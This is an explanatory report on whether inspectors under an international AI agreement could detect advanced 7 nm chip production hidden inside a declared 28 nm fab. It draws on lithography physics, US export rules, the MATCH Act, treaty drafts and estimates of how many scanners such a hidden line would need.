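# Hiding advanced chip production inside a declared mature-node fab

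## What a 28 nm fab does and what a hidden line would add

A semiconductor fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon. Fabs run different generations of manufacturing process, called nodes, which the industry labels with lengths such as 28 nm or 7 nm. The chips that train and run large AI models come from recent nodes. Cars, appliances and industrial equipment use chips from older nodes, which many more companies and countries can make.

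Enforcing an agreement that limits AI chips would require knowing which fabs can produce them. Each government could declare the location, node and capacity of its fabs, and an outside body could check the list. A fab declared as making chips at 28 nm and older nodes would then attract little attention. Mature and advanced production have a lot in common, which could help such a fab also run an advanced process without standing out.

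### One wafer's path through the fab

A wafer enters the fab blank and leaves with a grid of identical chips on it. In between, it goes through roughly the same sequence of steps many times, at least once for each patterned layer.

The loop starts with deposition, in which a machine coats the wafer with a thin film of insulator, metal or semiconductor. For lithography, a coating tool then spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive material, over the film, and a scanner shines light through a mask, the plate that carries the pattern for one exposure. The scanner's optics shrink the pattern onto one field of the wafer. According to ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of lithography machines, the scanner then shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, repeating this until the layer is complete. A developer washes away part of the resist, and an etching tool removes the film wherever the resist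 no longer covers it. On some layers, another machine fires ions into the silicon to change how it conducts. Finally, the fab strips the remaining resist, cleans the wafer and sends it through the loop again.

The fab takes measurements throughout the loop. Lithos Graphien, the pseudonym of a contributor with decades in the chip industry, explains the lithography part in *Litho World & Commerce* (2023). Before each exposure, the scanner locates the earlier pattern and aligns the new one to it. Afterwards, a separate tool measures overlay, the error in position between the two. If the error exceeds a few nanometres, the fab strips the resist and prints the layer again; otherwise, the wafer goes on to etching. This rework improves the result but uses scanner time. Graphien notes that a fab with a 30% rework rate would need 30% more scanners for the same output.

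A modern chip can have up to 100 layers and take up to four months to make, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. That page puts the number of steps in the hundreds, while ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* puts it in the thousands, probably because the two define a step differently.

Robots in a fab carry wafers between groups of similar machines, and each wafer returns to the same groups many times. This matters for verification because a hidden line could be a different route and set of recipes on machines that also serve the declared product, rather than a separate row of equipment. Even an advanced chip also needs the finest printing on only some of its layers. ASML describes chipmakers using its newest systems for the smallest features and older ones for the largest, so an advanced line could share much of a mature fab's ordinary equipment.

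### Node names and two kinds of transistor

Node names no longer match a dimension on the chip. Minimum metal pitch, the distance from one of a process's finest wires to the next, better indicates how hard the process is to print. The figures below for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, come from *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*, an early 2023 analysis by the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. The 28 nm row gives a typical value for that generation.

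| Process | Minimum metal pitch | Half-pitch (roughly one wire's width) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 nm, typical | about 90 nm | about 45 nm |
| TSMC 16 nm and 12 nm | 64 nm | 32 nm |
| TSMC 7 nm | 40 nm | 20 nm |
| TSMC 5 nm | 28 nm | 14 nm |

The 28 nm pitch in the last row belongs to the 5 nm node, and it shares a number with the 28 nm node only by coincidence.

The transistor also changed shape between 28 nm and 16 nm. A transistor is a switch in which a gate turns the current through a channel on and off. 28 nm logic uses planar transistors, in which the channel lies flat in the surface of the silicon and the gate sits on top. Shortening the channel makes the transistor smaller, but with the gate on only one side, more current leaks through when the switch is off. A FinFET reduces this leakage by standing the channel up as a thin fin and wrapping the gate over three sides. Logic chip manufacturers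 had largely moved to FinFETs by the 16/14 nm generation.

The change in transistor shape is more useful to a verifier than the change in process name, because a company can call a process whatever it likes. A cross-section of the finished chip under an electron microscope shows whether the transistors have fins, but the difficulty is getting hold of the chip.

### Why an immersion scanner proves nothing

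The smallest feature that a scanner can print in one exposure follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the smallest feature size. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how much light the optics can collect. The factor k₁ stands for everything else in the process, including how the light strikes the mask. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k₁.

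Scanners for fine layers have long used 193 nm light. A "dry" scanner, which has air between lens and wafer, has an NA of 0.93, according to SemiAnalysis. Even at the physical limit of k₁, its smallest half-pitch is 0.25 × 193 / 0.93, or about 52 nm, which is too coarse for the 45 nm half-pitch of a 28 nm process. An immersion scanner holds a film of water under the lens, which raises the NA to 1.35. With a k₁ of 0.27, the lowest that Graphien considers usable, the limit falls to about 38 nm, so a single exposure is enough for the finest 28 nm layers.

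Production at 28 nm already uses immersion scanners, so finding one in a declared 28 nm fab does not show an inspector whether the fab also makes advanced chips. Even the exact model may not settle the question. Graphien argued in 2023 that ASML's 1980Di, an immersion scanner that export rules then allowed Chinese fabs to buy, did not "block 7nm in the least". SemiAnalysis wrote that owners can reassign deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which use 248 nm or 193 nm light and include both dry and immersion machines, from one node to another. It added that Western governments do not know which node a given machine serves.

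One immersion exposure cannot print the 32 nm half-pitch of the 16 nm generation. Chipmakers can get past that limit with EUV scanners or multi-patterning. EUV scanners use 13.5 nm light, about a fourteenth of the immersion wavelength, and can print much finer patterns in one exposure. With multi-patterning, chipmakers still use the immersion scanner but build one fine layer from several exposures, or from one exposure followed by repeated deposition and etching. According to Graphien, a handful of critical layers at 7 nm took three to four passes through the scanner.

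Multi-patterning makes a fab's scanners a much weaker guide to which nodes it can produce. One form, self-aligned quadruple patterning, divides the printed pitch by four, so a scanner only has to print a 112 nm pitch (a 56 nm half-pitch) to reach the 28 nm pitch of TSMC's 5 nm process. SemiAnalysis calculates that an immersion scanner can do this at a k₁ of 0.391, well above the limit. By the same arithmetic, a dry 193 nm scanner could reach the 40 nm pitch of the 7 nm node at a k₁ of 0.385, so a lack of immersion scanners does not entirely rule out 7 nm production on paper. These calculations cover only resolution. SemiAnalysis calls overlay control critical but does not work out where it would rule a machine out, and it concedes that the dry route would be uneconomic by commercial standards.

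The formula has already caused trouble in export law. The US rules of October 2022 restricted scanners with a resolution of 45 nm or less, but fixed k₁ at 0.35 for the calculation. That gives an immersion scanner a nominal resolution of 50 nm, so immersion scanners escaped a restriction that seemed to cover them. The rules of October 2023 set k₁ at 0.25, which on paper covers every immersion scanner, including models too old for advanced chip production. Graphien suggested dropping the formula and specifying the maximum lens size. Anyone drafting a treaty annex on fab equipment would face the same problem.

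### Where the legal lines run

US law contains two definitions that bear on the boundary between mature and advanced logic chips, and they leave a gap between them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, classes a logic chip as an "advanced-node" circuit if its transistors are non-planar or its production node is 16/14 nm or less (*Definitions of Terms*, August 2026 text). Because FinFETs are non-planar, a chip made with them meets the definition whatever the maker calls the process. For the node, BIS refers readers to a figure in a 2016 industry roadmap rather than to any measurement on the chip.

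The rules for US chip subsidies under the CHIPS Act define mature chips. *Legacy semiconductor*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), covers logic "of the 28-nanometer generation or older," meaning a gate length of 28 nm or more in a planar transistor. It excludes FinFETs and their successors.

The best-developed draft of an AI agreement sets a different threshold, counting 28 nm chips as advanced. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full treaty text, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation. Article II defines "advanced computer chips" as those made with processes at least as advanced as 28 nm.

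| Text | Term | Planar 28 nm logic | Planar 22 or 20 nm logic | FinFET logic, 16/14 nm and newer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS | Advanced-node integrated circuit | no | no | yes |
| eCFR | Legacy semiconductor | yes | no | no |
| Scher and colleagues | Advanced computer chip | yes | yes | yes |

A fab that declared itself "28 nm" would count as a legacy fab under the subsidy rules but as a maker of advanced chips under the MIRI draft.

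Export law also has a provision for fabs whose node outsiders cannot confirm. BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, in its February 2025 version, requires a licence for goods going to a fab in China or certain other destinations if the exporter knows the fab makes advanced-node chips. For chipmaking equipment and some related goods, it also requires a licence if the exporter does not know whether the fab makes such chips. The rule applies to each "facility", which the National Law Review explains as the building where production at the restricted level occurs. A declaration system would also have to define the unit it covers, and the choice would matter for a site where wafers pass between buildings.

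### What the proposed agreements would require of fabs

The MIRI draft covers chips in more detail than fabs. Under Article V, states would register every cluster of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators, giving location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days. Article VI, on chip production, does not require a similar register of fabs. It would require monitoring of facilities "producing or potentially producing AI chips", starting with fabrication, and would halt AI chip production wherever monitoring is not feasible. It leaves the definition of these facilities and the monitoring methods to an annex that does not yet exist.

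The 28 nm threshold does not close this gap. Article VI applies it to trade, so sales of advanced non-AI chips, and of the equipment to make them, to states outside the agreement would need authorisation. Member states could trade these freely with each other. But transfers of equipment for making *AI chips* would need the consent of the agreement's Executive Council, which at the start means both the United States and China. An immersion scanner can belong to either category, depending on how its owner uses it after delivery. Unless the annex treats every immersion scanner as AI equipment, a member state could buy one freely for a 28 nm fab and later use it for something else.

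It is unclear how much of this the phrase "potentially producing" would cover. It could include every fab with immersion scanners, many of which will never make an AI chip, or only the known advanced plants. Scher and colleagues seem to have mainly the known plants in mind when they call monitoring feasible, since they point out that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which probably only two or three plants support. They mention China's emerging domestic supply chain as a caveat. They also consider a complete ban on new AI chips as a fallback, but accept that even a ban would require some monitoring to confirm that the remaining fabs make only other kinds of chip.

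*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) comes closer to a declared fab. It lists physical inspection and continuous monitoring of fabs among its verification methods, using inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. Inspectors would check, among other things, that a fab has the manufacturing capacity its owner claims and has no unauthorised production.

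Unauthorised production could happen in an undeclared fab or a declared one, and each requires a different kind of investigation. To find an undeclared fab, an intelligence agency has to locate a large building with a cleanroom and a heavy supply of power and water. Identifying that building as an undeclared fab is enough to establish a violation.

When a declared fab is misused, inspectors know the address and may have a right to enter, but the building, chemical deliveries, engineers and immersion scanners all have a legitimate explanation. A hidden line would add to the factory's normal activity: more scanner passes for each wafer, more deposition and etching around those passes, tighter overlay, the steps that form the fins, and perhaps an EUV machine. A verifier has to know what the declared output needs before counting any of this as excess.

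## Three views on checking a fab's declared node

People who study chip controls disagree about whether anyone could do this counting. Some think nobody can check how a country uses chipmaking tools once it has them, so the countries that make the tools should limit who gets them. Others think inspectors could check a fab's declared node if they had enough access. The lithographer Lithos Graphien wants the toolmaker to stay in the fabs, arguing that cutting off its service would do more harm than good.

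Only the advocates of inspection had treaties in mind. The other two arguments come from the debate over US export controls on China, which the US imposes without China's consent and without any right to enter Chinese fabs. Only some of their reasoning applies to an agreement.

### Limiting the tools

The bluntest position comes from SemiAnalysis, where Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) argued in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that Washington should treat all fabs in China as "fungible", or interchangeable, and assume that it cannot control how they use equipment after delivery. At the time, US rules restricted a few of the most advanced tools throughout China, but other equipment only for listed companies and for fabs making advanced chips. A fab that claimed to make mature chips could therefore import nearly everything an advanced line needs, apart from EUV scanners and a few other machines.

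Patel and colleagues describe several ways an advanced line can benefit from those imports. A wafer bridge, an enclosed automated track between two buildings, can carry wafers to the tools, as at SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. A buyer can also have tools delivered to a warehouse and install them elsewhere later, or it can set up a new company. Pengjin, for example, a start-up making gallium nitride chips, was free to import most advanced equipment while it built a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a maker of advanced logic chips on the US list of restricted companies. Patel and colleagues place both firms in a network controlled by the Chinese technology group Huawei, and estimate that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. They think such companies appear faster than regulators can list them.

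A process can sometimes fall outside a limit without the producer moving anything. The 2022 US rules covered a memory process at the Chinese company CXMT, but the 2023 rules changed how its dimensions were calculated, which put the same process outside the limit. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT also renamed the node from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm.

The main proposal in the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) is to base export rules only on the machine, whatever node the buyer declares. Regulators would set limits on a scanner's lens aperture, wavelength, overlay accuracy and use of immersion. They would then no longer have to show that a buyer or exporter knew about any misuse.

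Fedasiuk and Torres also propose a "presumption of denial" for lithography exports to all of China, meaning that regulators would refuse licences by default. They would limit servicing of scanners already in China, which they say need specialised maintenance about every six months. The United States would first ask the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching rules. If that failed, it could use the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to foreign goods that depend on US technology. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that Chinese firms might buy restricted parts separately and assemble them, and would extend the controls to vital components later. They consider this less urgent because assembling a scanner from parts is much harder than buying one.

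They also say that these limits would spare some DUV machines, but the cutoff is hard to place. One of their examples is a scanner that was designed for 28 nm chips but that SMIC has been testing for 7 nm. A limit strict enough to cover that scanner would also keep it from a fab that really makes 28 nm chips.

In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025), a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told a House subcommittee that Washington should stop exports to China of every tool that can process 300 mm wafers. Advanced production uses only 300 mm wafers, but most fabs at 90 nm and below use them too. The rule would also slow the growth of China's mature production, which McGuire counts as a benefit because he does not want China to dominate that market. He argues that country-wide limits are easier to run than limits on listed companies and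 leave fewer opportunities to divert tools within China.

Supporters of a cut-off also think time is short. Nick Brown, co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a US think tank, made this case in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. China has been importing roughly 90 immersion scanners a year. At that rate, according to the podcast's summary, it could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade.

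The physical part of this argument applies to a treaty as much as to export controls, since under either one a scanner can serve two nodes and a bridge can connect two buildings. But the claim that nobody can check how a fab uses its tools is about regulators who cannot enter the fab. Patel and colleagues themselves ask for repeated end-use checks because a fab can easily change what it makes after installation, so they must think such checks can find something.

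China already has several hundred immersion scanners. Banning sales of new ones would limit how many more it could get, but would not show a treaty's inspectors which existing fabs keep to their declarations. McGuire's point about wafer size could help a little, since inspectors could give low priority to fabs equipped only for smaller wafers.

### The MATCH Act

Much of this thinking has gone into the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both houses of Congress introduced in April 2026. One of its aims is to prevent five Chinese companies from buying equipment for older fabs and later moving it to advanced ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026).

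Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* sets out the main terms as they stood that spring:

- No one could export immersion DUV scanners to any buyer in China. An amendment removed a similar ban on cryogenic etching tools.
- SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC would face a presumption of denial for equipment, spare parts and servicing. This would cover all their fabs, subsidiaries and affiliates, including any that they set up later.
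- US agencies would have 60 days to identify the equipment and facilities covered. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States extended its own rules to their companies.

The servicing terms would close a gap between US and allied rules. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not service equipment in Chinese fabs known to make advanced chips, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still may.

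The House and Senate versions of the MATCH Act set different deadlines. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X opposing the bill, gives 240 days for the House text. The Senate version, Amendment 6585 to the annual defence bill, allows 150 days and one extension of up to 90, for the same maximum. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the Senate text would require the Commerce Department to act against foreign suppliers once diplomacy was exhausted and further delay would damage US security.

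By early December 2026, the MATCH Act was close to passing as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quoted a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for a group of chip bills. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cited unnamed sources who said his was the last approval needed to include the MATCH Act in the final defence bill. Congress had not yet released or passed the final text.

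Eastland also reported a late change to the servicing terms, under which toolmakers would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban. This change may matter less than it seems to, because the Senate version that Zhang described already used licences, with a policy of refusing them. Its effect depends largely on whether the final text keeps that policy.

### Objections from toolmakers, the Netherlands and China

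The Dutch government has tried to stop the bill, as foreign minister Tom Berendsen said openly on a visit to Beijing in November 2026. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the government regards export controls as a national matter and prefers to license sales case by case. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and argued that the restrictions would speed up China's work on competing machines.

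China protested against the Dutch scanner controls of 2023, and analysts expect it to retaliate against European companies if the MATCH Act passes. China also has decrees that penalise firms for breaking contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML could therefore face penalties in either the US or China for obeying the other country's rules.

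A broad ban would also affect fabs that have nothing to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips and could not expand that production without new DUV machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The article adds that sales to China help pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead.

Patel and colleagues reject the argument about lost sales. They point out that US toolmakers did very well in the two years after the 2022 controls, and they expect Chinese suppliers to take over the easier kinds of equipment whatever the West does. Their figures are weaker evidence about the effect of a ban on all immersion scanners, because the toolmakers did well partly by selling China what the rules still allowed. They concede that their own toughest option, which would require a licence for restricted buyers to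 receive or service any tool with US content, would offend allies and provoke a severe response from China.

The harm to mature production matters more for a treaty than for export controls. An agreement that lets a country keep its 28 nm fabs has to let those fabs buy and maintain scanners, because otherwise the country would gain little by declaring the fabs.

### Keeping the toolmaker in the fab

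Graphien objects to a servicing ban for another reason. @lithos_graphein (2026), in *Lithography War*, estimates that China has about 350 immersion scanners in operation and predicts that if ASML had to leave, Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned toolmaker, would take over servicing them. It could then take the machines apart and collect the operating data that ASML uses to improve them, which even the fabs cannot see. With that knowledge, China could build its own scanners, and Western export controls on them would stop working.

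On this account there is no hurry, because chips made with China's present scanners will become obsolete. Selling China some immersion scanners also keeps competitors out. Graphien argues that the Japanese manufacturer Nikon makes immersion scanners as good as ASML's but cannot get them into advanced fabs. Hardwareluxx's *Lithografie im Chipkrieg*, a German summary of the article, explains that a fab built around ASML machines has trouble matching another maker's scanner to them in overlay.

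However, Aishengna has started making immersion scanners without waiting for ASML to leave. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* reports that production is under way in small numbers, with about five scanners planned for 2026 and roughly 20 for 2027. That is still far fewer than ASML makes, and the scanners may not maintain their overlay accuracy in daily production. But their production weakens the claim that China can build such scanners only with ASML's data.

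Estimates of how long the scanners would run without ASML vary widely. Patel and colleagues thought that under their strictest controls Chinese fabs would be badly handicapped, and perhaps unable to operate, within six months. IO+ estimates 12 to 18 months before yields, the share of working chips, start to fall. In 2024, Lithos Graphien wrote in *Lithography* that an immersion scanner can often run for months without maintenance and much longer before it needs a part, but that without parts it would eventually become an "idle boat anchor". In the 2026 article's forecast, a local company keeps the same machines running and learns from them. Both could be true for different machines, since a company could strip some scanners to repair others, but the later forecast assumes Chinese engineers are much more capable. Nobody has been able to test these estimates because ASML is still in China.

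In the 2024 article, Graphien also made the claim most relevant to a hidden line, that no Chinese company "can run these tools in secret", because ASML accounts for every one of them. This would make it hard to hide a scanner. But ASML could account for a scanner without knowing which product it is printing, and a declared 28 nm fab has no need to hide its scanners.

Graphien also suggested that ASML could issue a software update that worsens a restricted scanner's overlay to 2.5 nm, the level the rules allowed, and reverse it if the rules changed. One reader replied that Chinese engineers would be able to restore the original performance. Under a treaty, such a limit could keep a scanner suitable for mature chips while making advanced ones harder to produce, but someone would have to check that the software was still in place.

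Graphien wants to preserve Western control of lithography and does not discuss treaties, but a verifier would have reason to worry about ASML leaving. If a Chinese company took over servicing, the maintenance records would belong to a firm under the government being checked. Patel and colleagues also list the loss of tool data among the drawbacks of their strictest option, though they doubt how useful the data is, because Chinese law restricts sharing it abroad. An agreement would have to settle who may see that data, and China would have to consent.

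### Letting inspectors in

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which two MIRI researchers wrote in their own name, differs in assuming that governments badly want an agreement and will admit inspectors, though some may cheat with all the resources of a state. Most of the technical methods it covers still need years of research. Its central argument is that access can often replace these methods, because inspectors can go and look when no instrument can establish a fact from a distance.

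According to the same paper, whistleblower programmes and interviews should work well, including for checking claims about chip production. They may be the best answer to the view that a scanner's use can't be checked. An outsider may not be able to tell which node a scanner is used for, but the engineers who write its settings and the people who measure the wafers can. A government could forbid them to talk and punish those who did, but it would have to keep many of them quiet for years.

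The paper's scheme would track AI chips from production rather than search for secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is narrow. Monitoring fabs is one way to make the first count of chips, which inspectors and cameras, or devices on the chips, would then keep track of. A hidden line would make that count too low because its chips would leave a fab that nobody was monitoring for AI chips, so the method can work only if someone has first correctly identified which fabs make them.

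Sorting fabs by node is harder than counting chips in a data centre. An inspector can find and mark an AI chip, but would see only a small part of a months-long process in one visit to a fab. Negotiators will not have a procedure to debate until someone writes the annex missing from the MIRI treaty draft.

Limits on tools can complement inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify* notes that export controls make verification easier by concentrating AI chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate. Likewise, if fewer fabs have suitable scanners, inspectors have fewer places to visit and can spend longer in each.

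### Where the facts would decide

Much of the disagreement is about how large a trace a hidden line would leave. If 7 nm production needs far more immersion scanners than a fab's declared output can explain, an inspector could find the surplus by counting them. But if a useful line fits into the spare capacity of a large 28 nm fab, a count would miss it, and limiting the tools would look wiser than counting them. The added etching, deposition and measurement steps may leave a clearer trace than the scanners do, or they may be indistinguishable from a busy fab's ordinary work.

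An EUV scanner would be much stronger evidence, because 28 nm production doesn't use one. But it would help a verifier only if the hidden line needed EUV and the scanner was hard to conceal.

A government with no access to a fab has to rely on what is visible from outside to check its declared node. Patel and colleagues used satellite photographs to find suspicious neighbouring fabs with little effort. The photographs show that two companies could easily share tools, but the buildings may look much the same whether or not they do.

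Toolmakers' records could fill part of that gap if they show how a fab uses a scanner as well as where the scanner is. If they do not, ASML's presence would help a treaty mainly by keeping the list of machines complete. Inspectors would then have to determine the node themselves from the wafers, process records and staff, and a government with trade secrets to protect would have to give them enough access to all three.

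## How many extra immersion scanners a hidden line needs

A hidden 7 nm line would print its wafers on the same kind of immersion scanner as the declared 28 nm product. An inspector counting machines would therefore look for more scanners than the declared product needs. The size of the surplus depends on how many times each wafer passes through a scanner and how many passes a scanner can complete in a month. Neither number is fixed, because a fab can trade scanner time for accuracy.

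### Overlay on one scanner and across several

Every scanner distorts the pattern slightly differently. When a fab prints two layers on the same scanner, much of the distortion repeats, so the layers line up better than if it had used two scanners. Manufacturers therefore publish two overlay figures. Nikon's *Products archive* defines single-machine overlay as a scanner's accuracy against itself. It gives a separate figure for one scanner against another of the same model, which the industry usually calls matched-machine overlay.

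Fabs rarely keep a wafer on one scanner. Graphien explains in *Litho World & Commerce* that high-volume fabs match a set of scanners so that a wafer can go to any of them, even though this nearly doubles the overlay error. The table compares ASML's recent immersion models.

| ASML model | Single-machine overlay | Matched-machine overlay | Wafers per hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.6 nm | 2.5 nm | 275 |
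| NXT:1980Fi | – | 2.5 nm | 330 |
| NXT:2000i | 1.4 nm | – | 275 |
| NXT:2050i | 1.0 nm | about 1.5 nm | 295 |
| NXT:2100i | 0.9 nm | 1.3 nm | 295 |

The overlay figures for the 1980Di come from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* product page, and its speed comes from ASML (2015), the press release announcing the machine. The 1980Fi row comes from ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* page. The 2000i and 2050i figures come from Raaijmakers (2021), a report on a talk by ASML's Bart Paarhuis. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* page claims a 13% improvement in matched overlay over the 2050i, which implies about 1.5 nm for the 2050i.

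For 7 nm chips, ASML worked with a total overlay error of 3.5 nm on the wafer, which left the scanner a budget of 2.5 nm, according to Shilov (2018), in *ASML Ships Twinscan NXT:2000i Scanner for 7nm and 5nm DUV*. The 1980Di just meets that budget across matched machines. Graphien, however, treats 2.5 nm as the point where matched machines failed at 7 nm. Both accounts can be right if 2.5 nm is the edge of what works, since ASML's figure was generic and each chipmaker sets its own requirements. Keeping the critical layers on a single machine would reduce the error to 1.6 nm and leave some margin.

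A 28 nm fab can easily justify owning one of the 1980 models. ASML describes the 1980Fi as a machine for moderately demanding layers in both advanced and mature nodes, and it is also the fastest in the table. The 2050i and 2100i would be harder to explain. They are only about 7% faster than the 1980Di, and their main advantage is accuracy that 28 nm chips don't need. Shilov's *Dutch government bans even simpler chipmaking tools from export to China* describes both as designed for advanced processes and reports that the Dutch government revoked ASML's licence to ship them to China. An inspector who found either model in a declared 28 nm fab would have good reason to ask what it was for.

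Published overlay figures are limits the maker promises to meet, and a machine may do better. ASML's 2015 press release reported a single-machine overlay of 1.2 nm for the 1980Di, compared with 1.6 nm on the product page, although the test conditions may have differed. According to Graphien, the 2023 Dutch export rules, which allowed exports of the 1980Di, set their limit at a single-machine overlay of 1.5 nm. A treaty annex with an overlay limit would have to specify the test as well as the number.

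### What accuracy costs in scanner time

Sending a wafer back to the same scanner for each critical layer requires no extra exposures, but the wafer has to wait whenever that scanner is busy or broken, even if the others are idle. Graphien thinks a fab could tolerate these delays for a handful of layers, because ASML's immersion scanners are available more than 97% of the time and its engineers arrive within hours of a serious failure. The practice should be visible in the fab's routing records, because some wafers would return repeatedly to one machine, which ordinary 28 nm production has little need for.

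Locating more alignment marks before each exposure shows more accurately how earlier processing has warped the wafer, but it slows the scanner down. According to Raaijmakers, the 2000i measured 28 marks at 275 wafers an hour. At 295 wafers an hour, there was time for only 20 marks until ASML redesigned the measurement for the 2050i, which made time for 55.

The first two figures imply that each mark takes about 0.11 seconds. Doubling the marks on a 2000i would then add about three seconds to a 13-second cycle, cutting its speed by about a fifth, to roughly 220 wafers an hour. This estimate is rough because it assumes that measurement alone determines the scanner's speed.

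Reworking more wafers would also improve overlay. A fab would normally keep the rework rate low to save scanner time, but a government that wanted a few thousand advanced wafers badly enough might accept the extra passes.

Graphien also mentions self-aligned integration, which avoids much of this by using a complex series of process steps that makes tight overlay control unnecessary. The tools for these steps also serve much older nodes, so Graphien expects export rules to be very difficult to enforce. A hidden line that used this method would need less from its scanners and more from its other equipment, so an inspector would have to check that equipment too.

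### Exposures per wafer

SemiWiki, a website about the chip industry, calls 28 nm the last node that does not require double patterning. Several analysts have published similar estimates of the total number of masks or exposures for 7 nm without EUV.

| Source | 28 nm | 16/14 nm | 7 nm without EUV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gartner analyst, 2016 | 50 | 66 | more than 80 |
| Fab cycle-time article | 40–50 | 60 | 80–85 |
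| Jones, cost model | – | – | 83 |
| SemiWiki, on TSMC | – | about 54 | 78 |

The Gartner figures appear in *7nm Fab Challenges* and the second row comes from *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, both articles in the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering. Jones (2018) modelled a fab in Taiwan starting 40,000 wafers a month. SemiWiki estimated 78 masks for TSMC's first 7 nm process. TSMC published only the ratio of masks at 7 nm to masks at 16 nm, about 1.44, so SemiWiki's estimate implies about 54 masks at 16 nm. That is well below Gartner's 66, which suggests that the analysts count differently or mean different versions of the process.

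According to an American Enterprise Institute report, a 7 nm chip goes through "more than 80 lithography steps", and a dozen or so critical layers must then be doubled or quadrupled. The total of more than 80 is about right, but it comes from the Gartner forecast, which already includes multi-patterning. Doubling or quadrupling a dozen layers on top of that would produce 92 to 116 passes, more than any of the estimates in the table.

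The total of 83 masks in Jones's model already includes the extra exposures. His version with EUV replaces three immersion exposures with one EUV exposure on each of five contact and wiring-connection levels. This saves ten exposures, and the mask count falls by exactly ten, to 73.

A verifier counting immersion scanners needs to know how many of the 80 or so exposures use immersion, because many print coarse patterns on dry or older machines. The closest figure comes from Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, who compared 34 lithography steps at 7 nm, using only immersion, with 6 at 28 nm in Semiconductor Engineering's *Fab Challenges At 7nm And 5nm*. Since a 28 nm chip has 40 to 50 layers, the 6 must cover only the critical ones, and the 34 presumably does too.

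Wennink was arguing for EUV, which his company sells, so he had a reason to make immersion look laborious. His colleague Martin van den Brink went further, predicting in eeNews Europe's *7nm EUV could ease 10nm squeeze, says ASML* that some 7 nm layers would need as many as 13 immersion passes. That is far more than Graphien's three to four, which describes the node after production began.

Part of the difference may come from the kind of multi-patterning used. Self-aligned methods save some exposures but need others to cut the lines, so two 7 nm processes with similar features can need quite different amounts of scanner time.

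The mask totals suggest an upper range for immersion exposures at 7 nm. A 7 nm process has roughly 35 to 40 more masks than a 28 nm process with 45 masks. If the 28 nm process uses immersion for 10 of its masks and every additional mask at 7 nm needs immersion, the 7 nm process would have 45 to 50 immersion exposures. The example below uses illustrative round numbers close to Wennink's, with 10 exposures for 28 nm and 35 for 7 nm.

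### A fab with 40,000 declared wafers and 3,000 hidden ones

Suppose a declared fab starts 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and secretly adds 3,000 at 7 nm. A scanner that processed 275 wafers an hour without stopping would make about 2.4 million passes a year, which is the ceiling the American Enterprise Institute uses. Real scanners make fewer passes because they stop for maintenance and lose time between batches of wafers.

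ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* page gives a better basis for a realistic rate. The best daily output it reports is 4,600 wafers, about 70% of the 6,600 that the machine would print at its rated speed over 24 hours. Applying the same share to a whole year gives:

275 × 24 × 365 × 0.70 ≈ 1.69 million passes a year, or about 140,500 a month

This is still optimistic for that model, since few fabs will match a record every day of the year.

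The declared product needs 40,000 × 10 = 400,000 immersion passes a month, and the hidden line needs 3,000 × 35 = 105,000. For a harder case, suppose the hidden wafers run at two-thirds of normal speed and the fab reprints 30% of their exposures. The hidden line then uses as much scanner time as 204,750 normal passes. The table also includes a hidden line ten times as large, with the same declared output.

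| Monthly production | Equivalent full-speed passes | Scanners' worth of work | Scanners needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40,000 declared | 400,000 | 2.8 | 3 |
| plus 3,000 hidden | 505,000 | 3.6 | 4 |
| plus 3,000 hidden, slower and with rework | 604,750 | 4.3 | 5 |
| plus 30,000 hidden | 1,450,000 | 10.3 | 11 |
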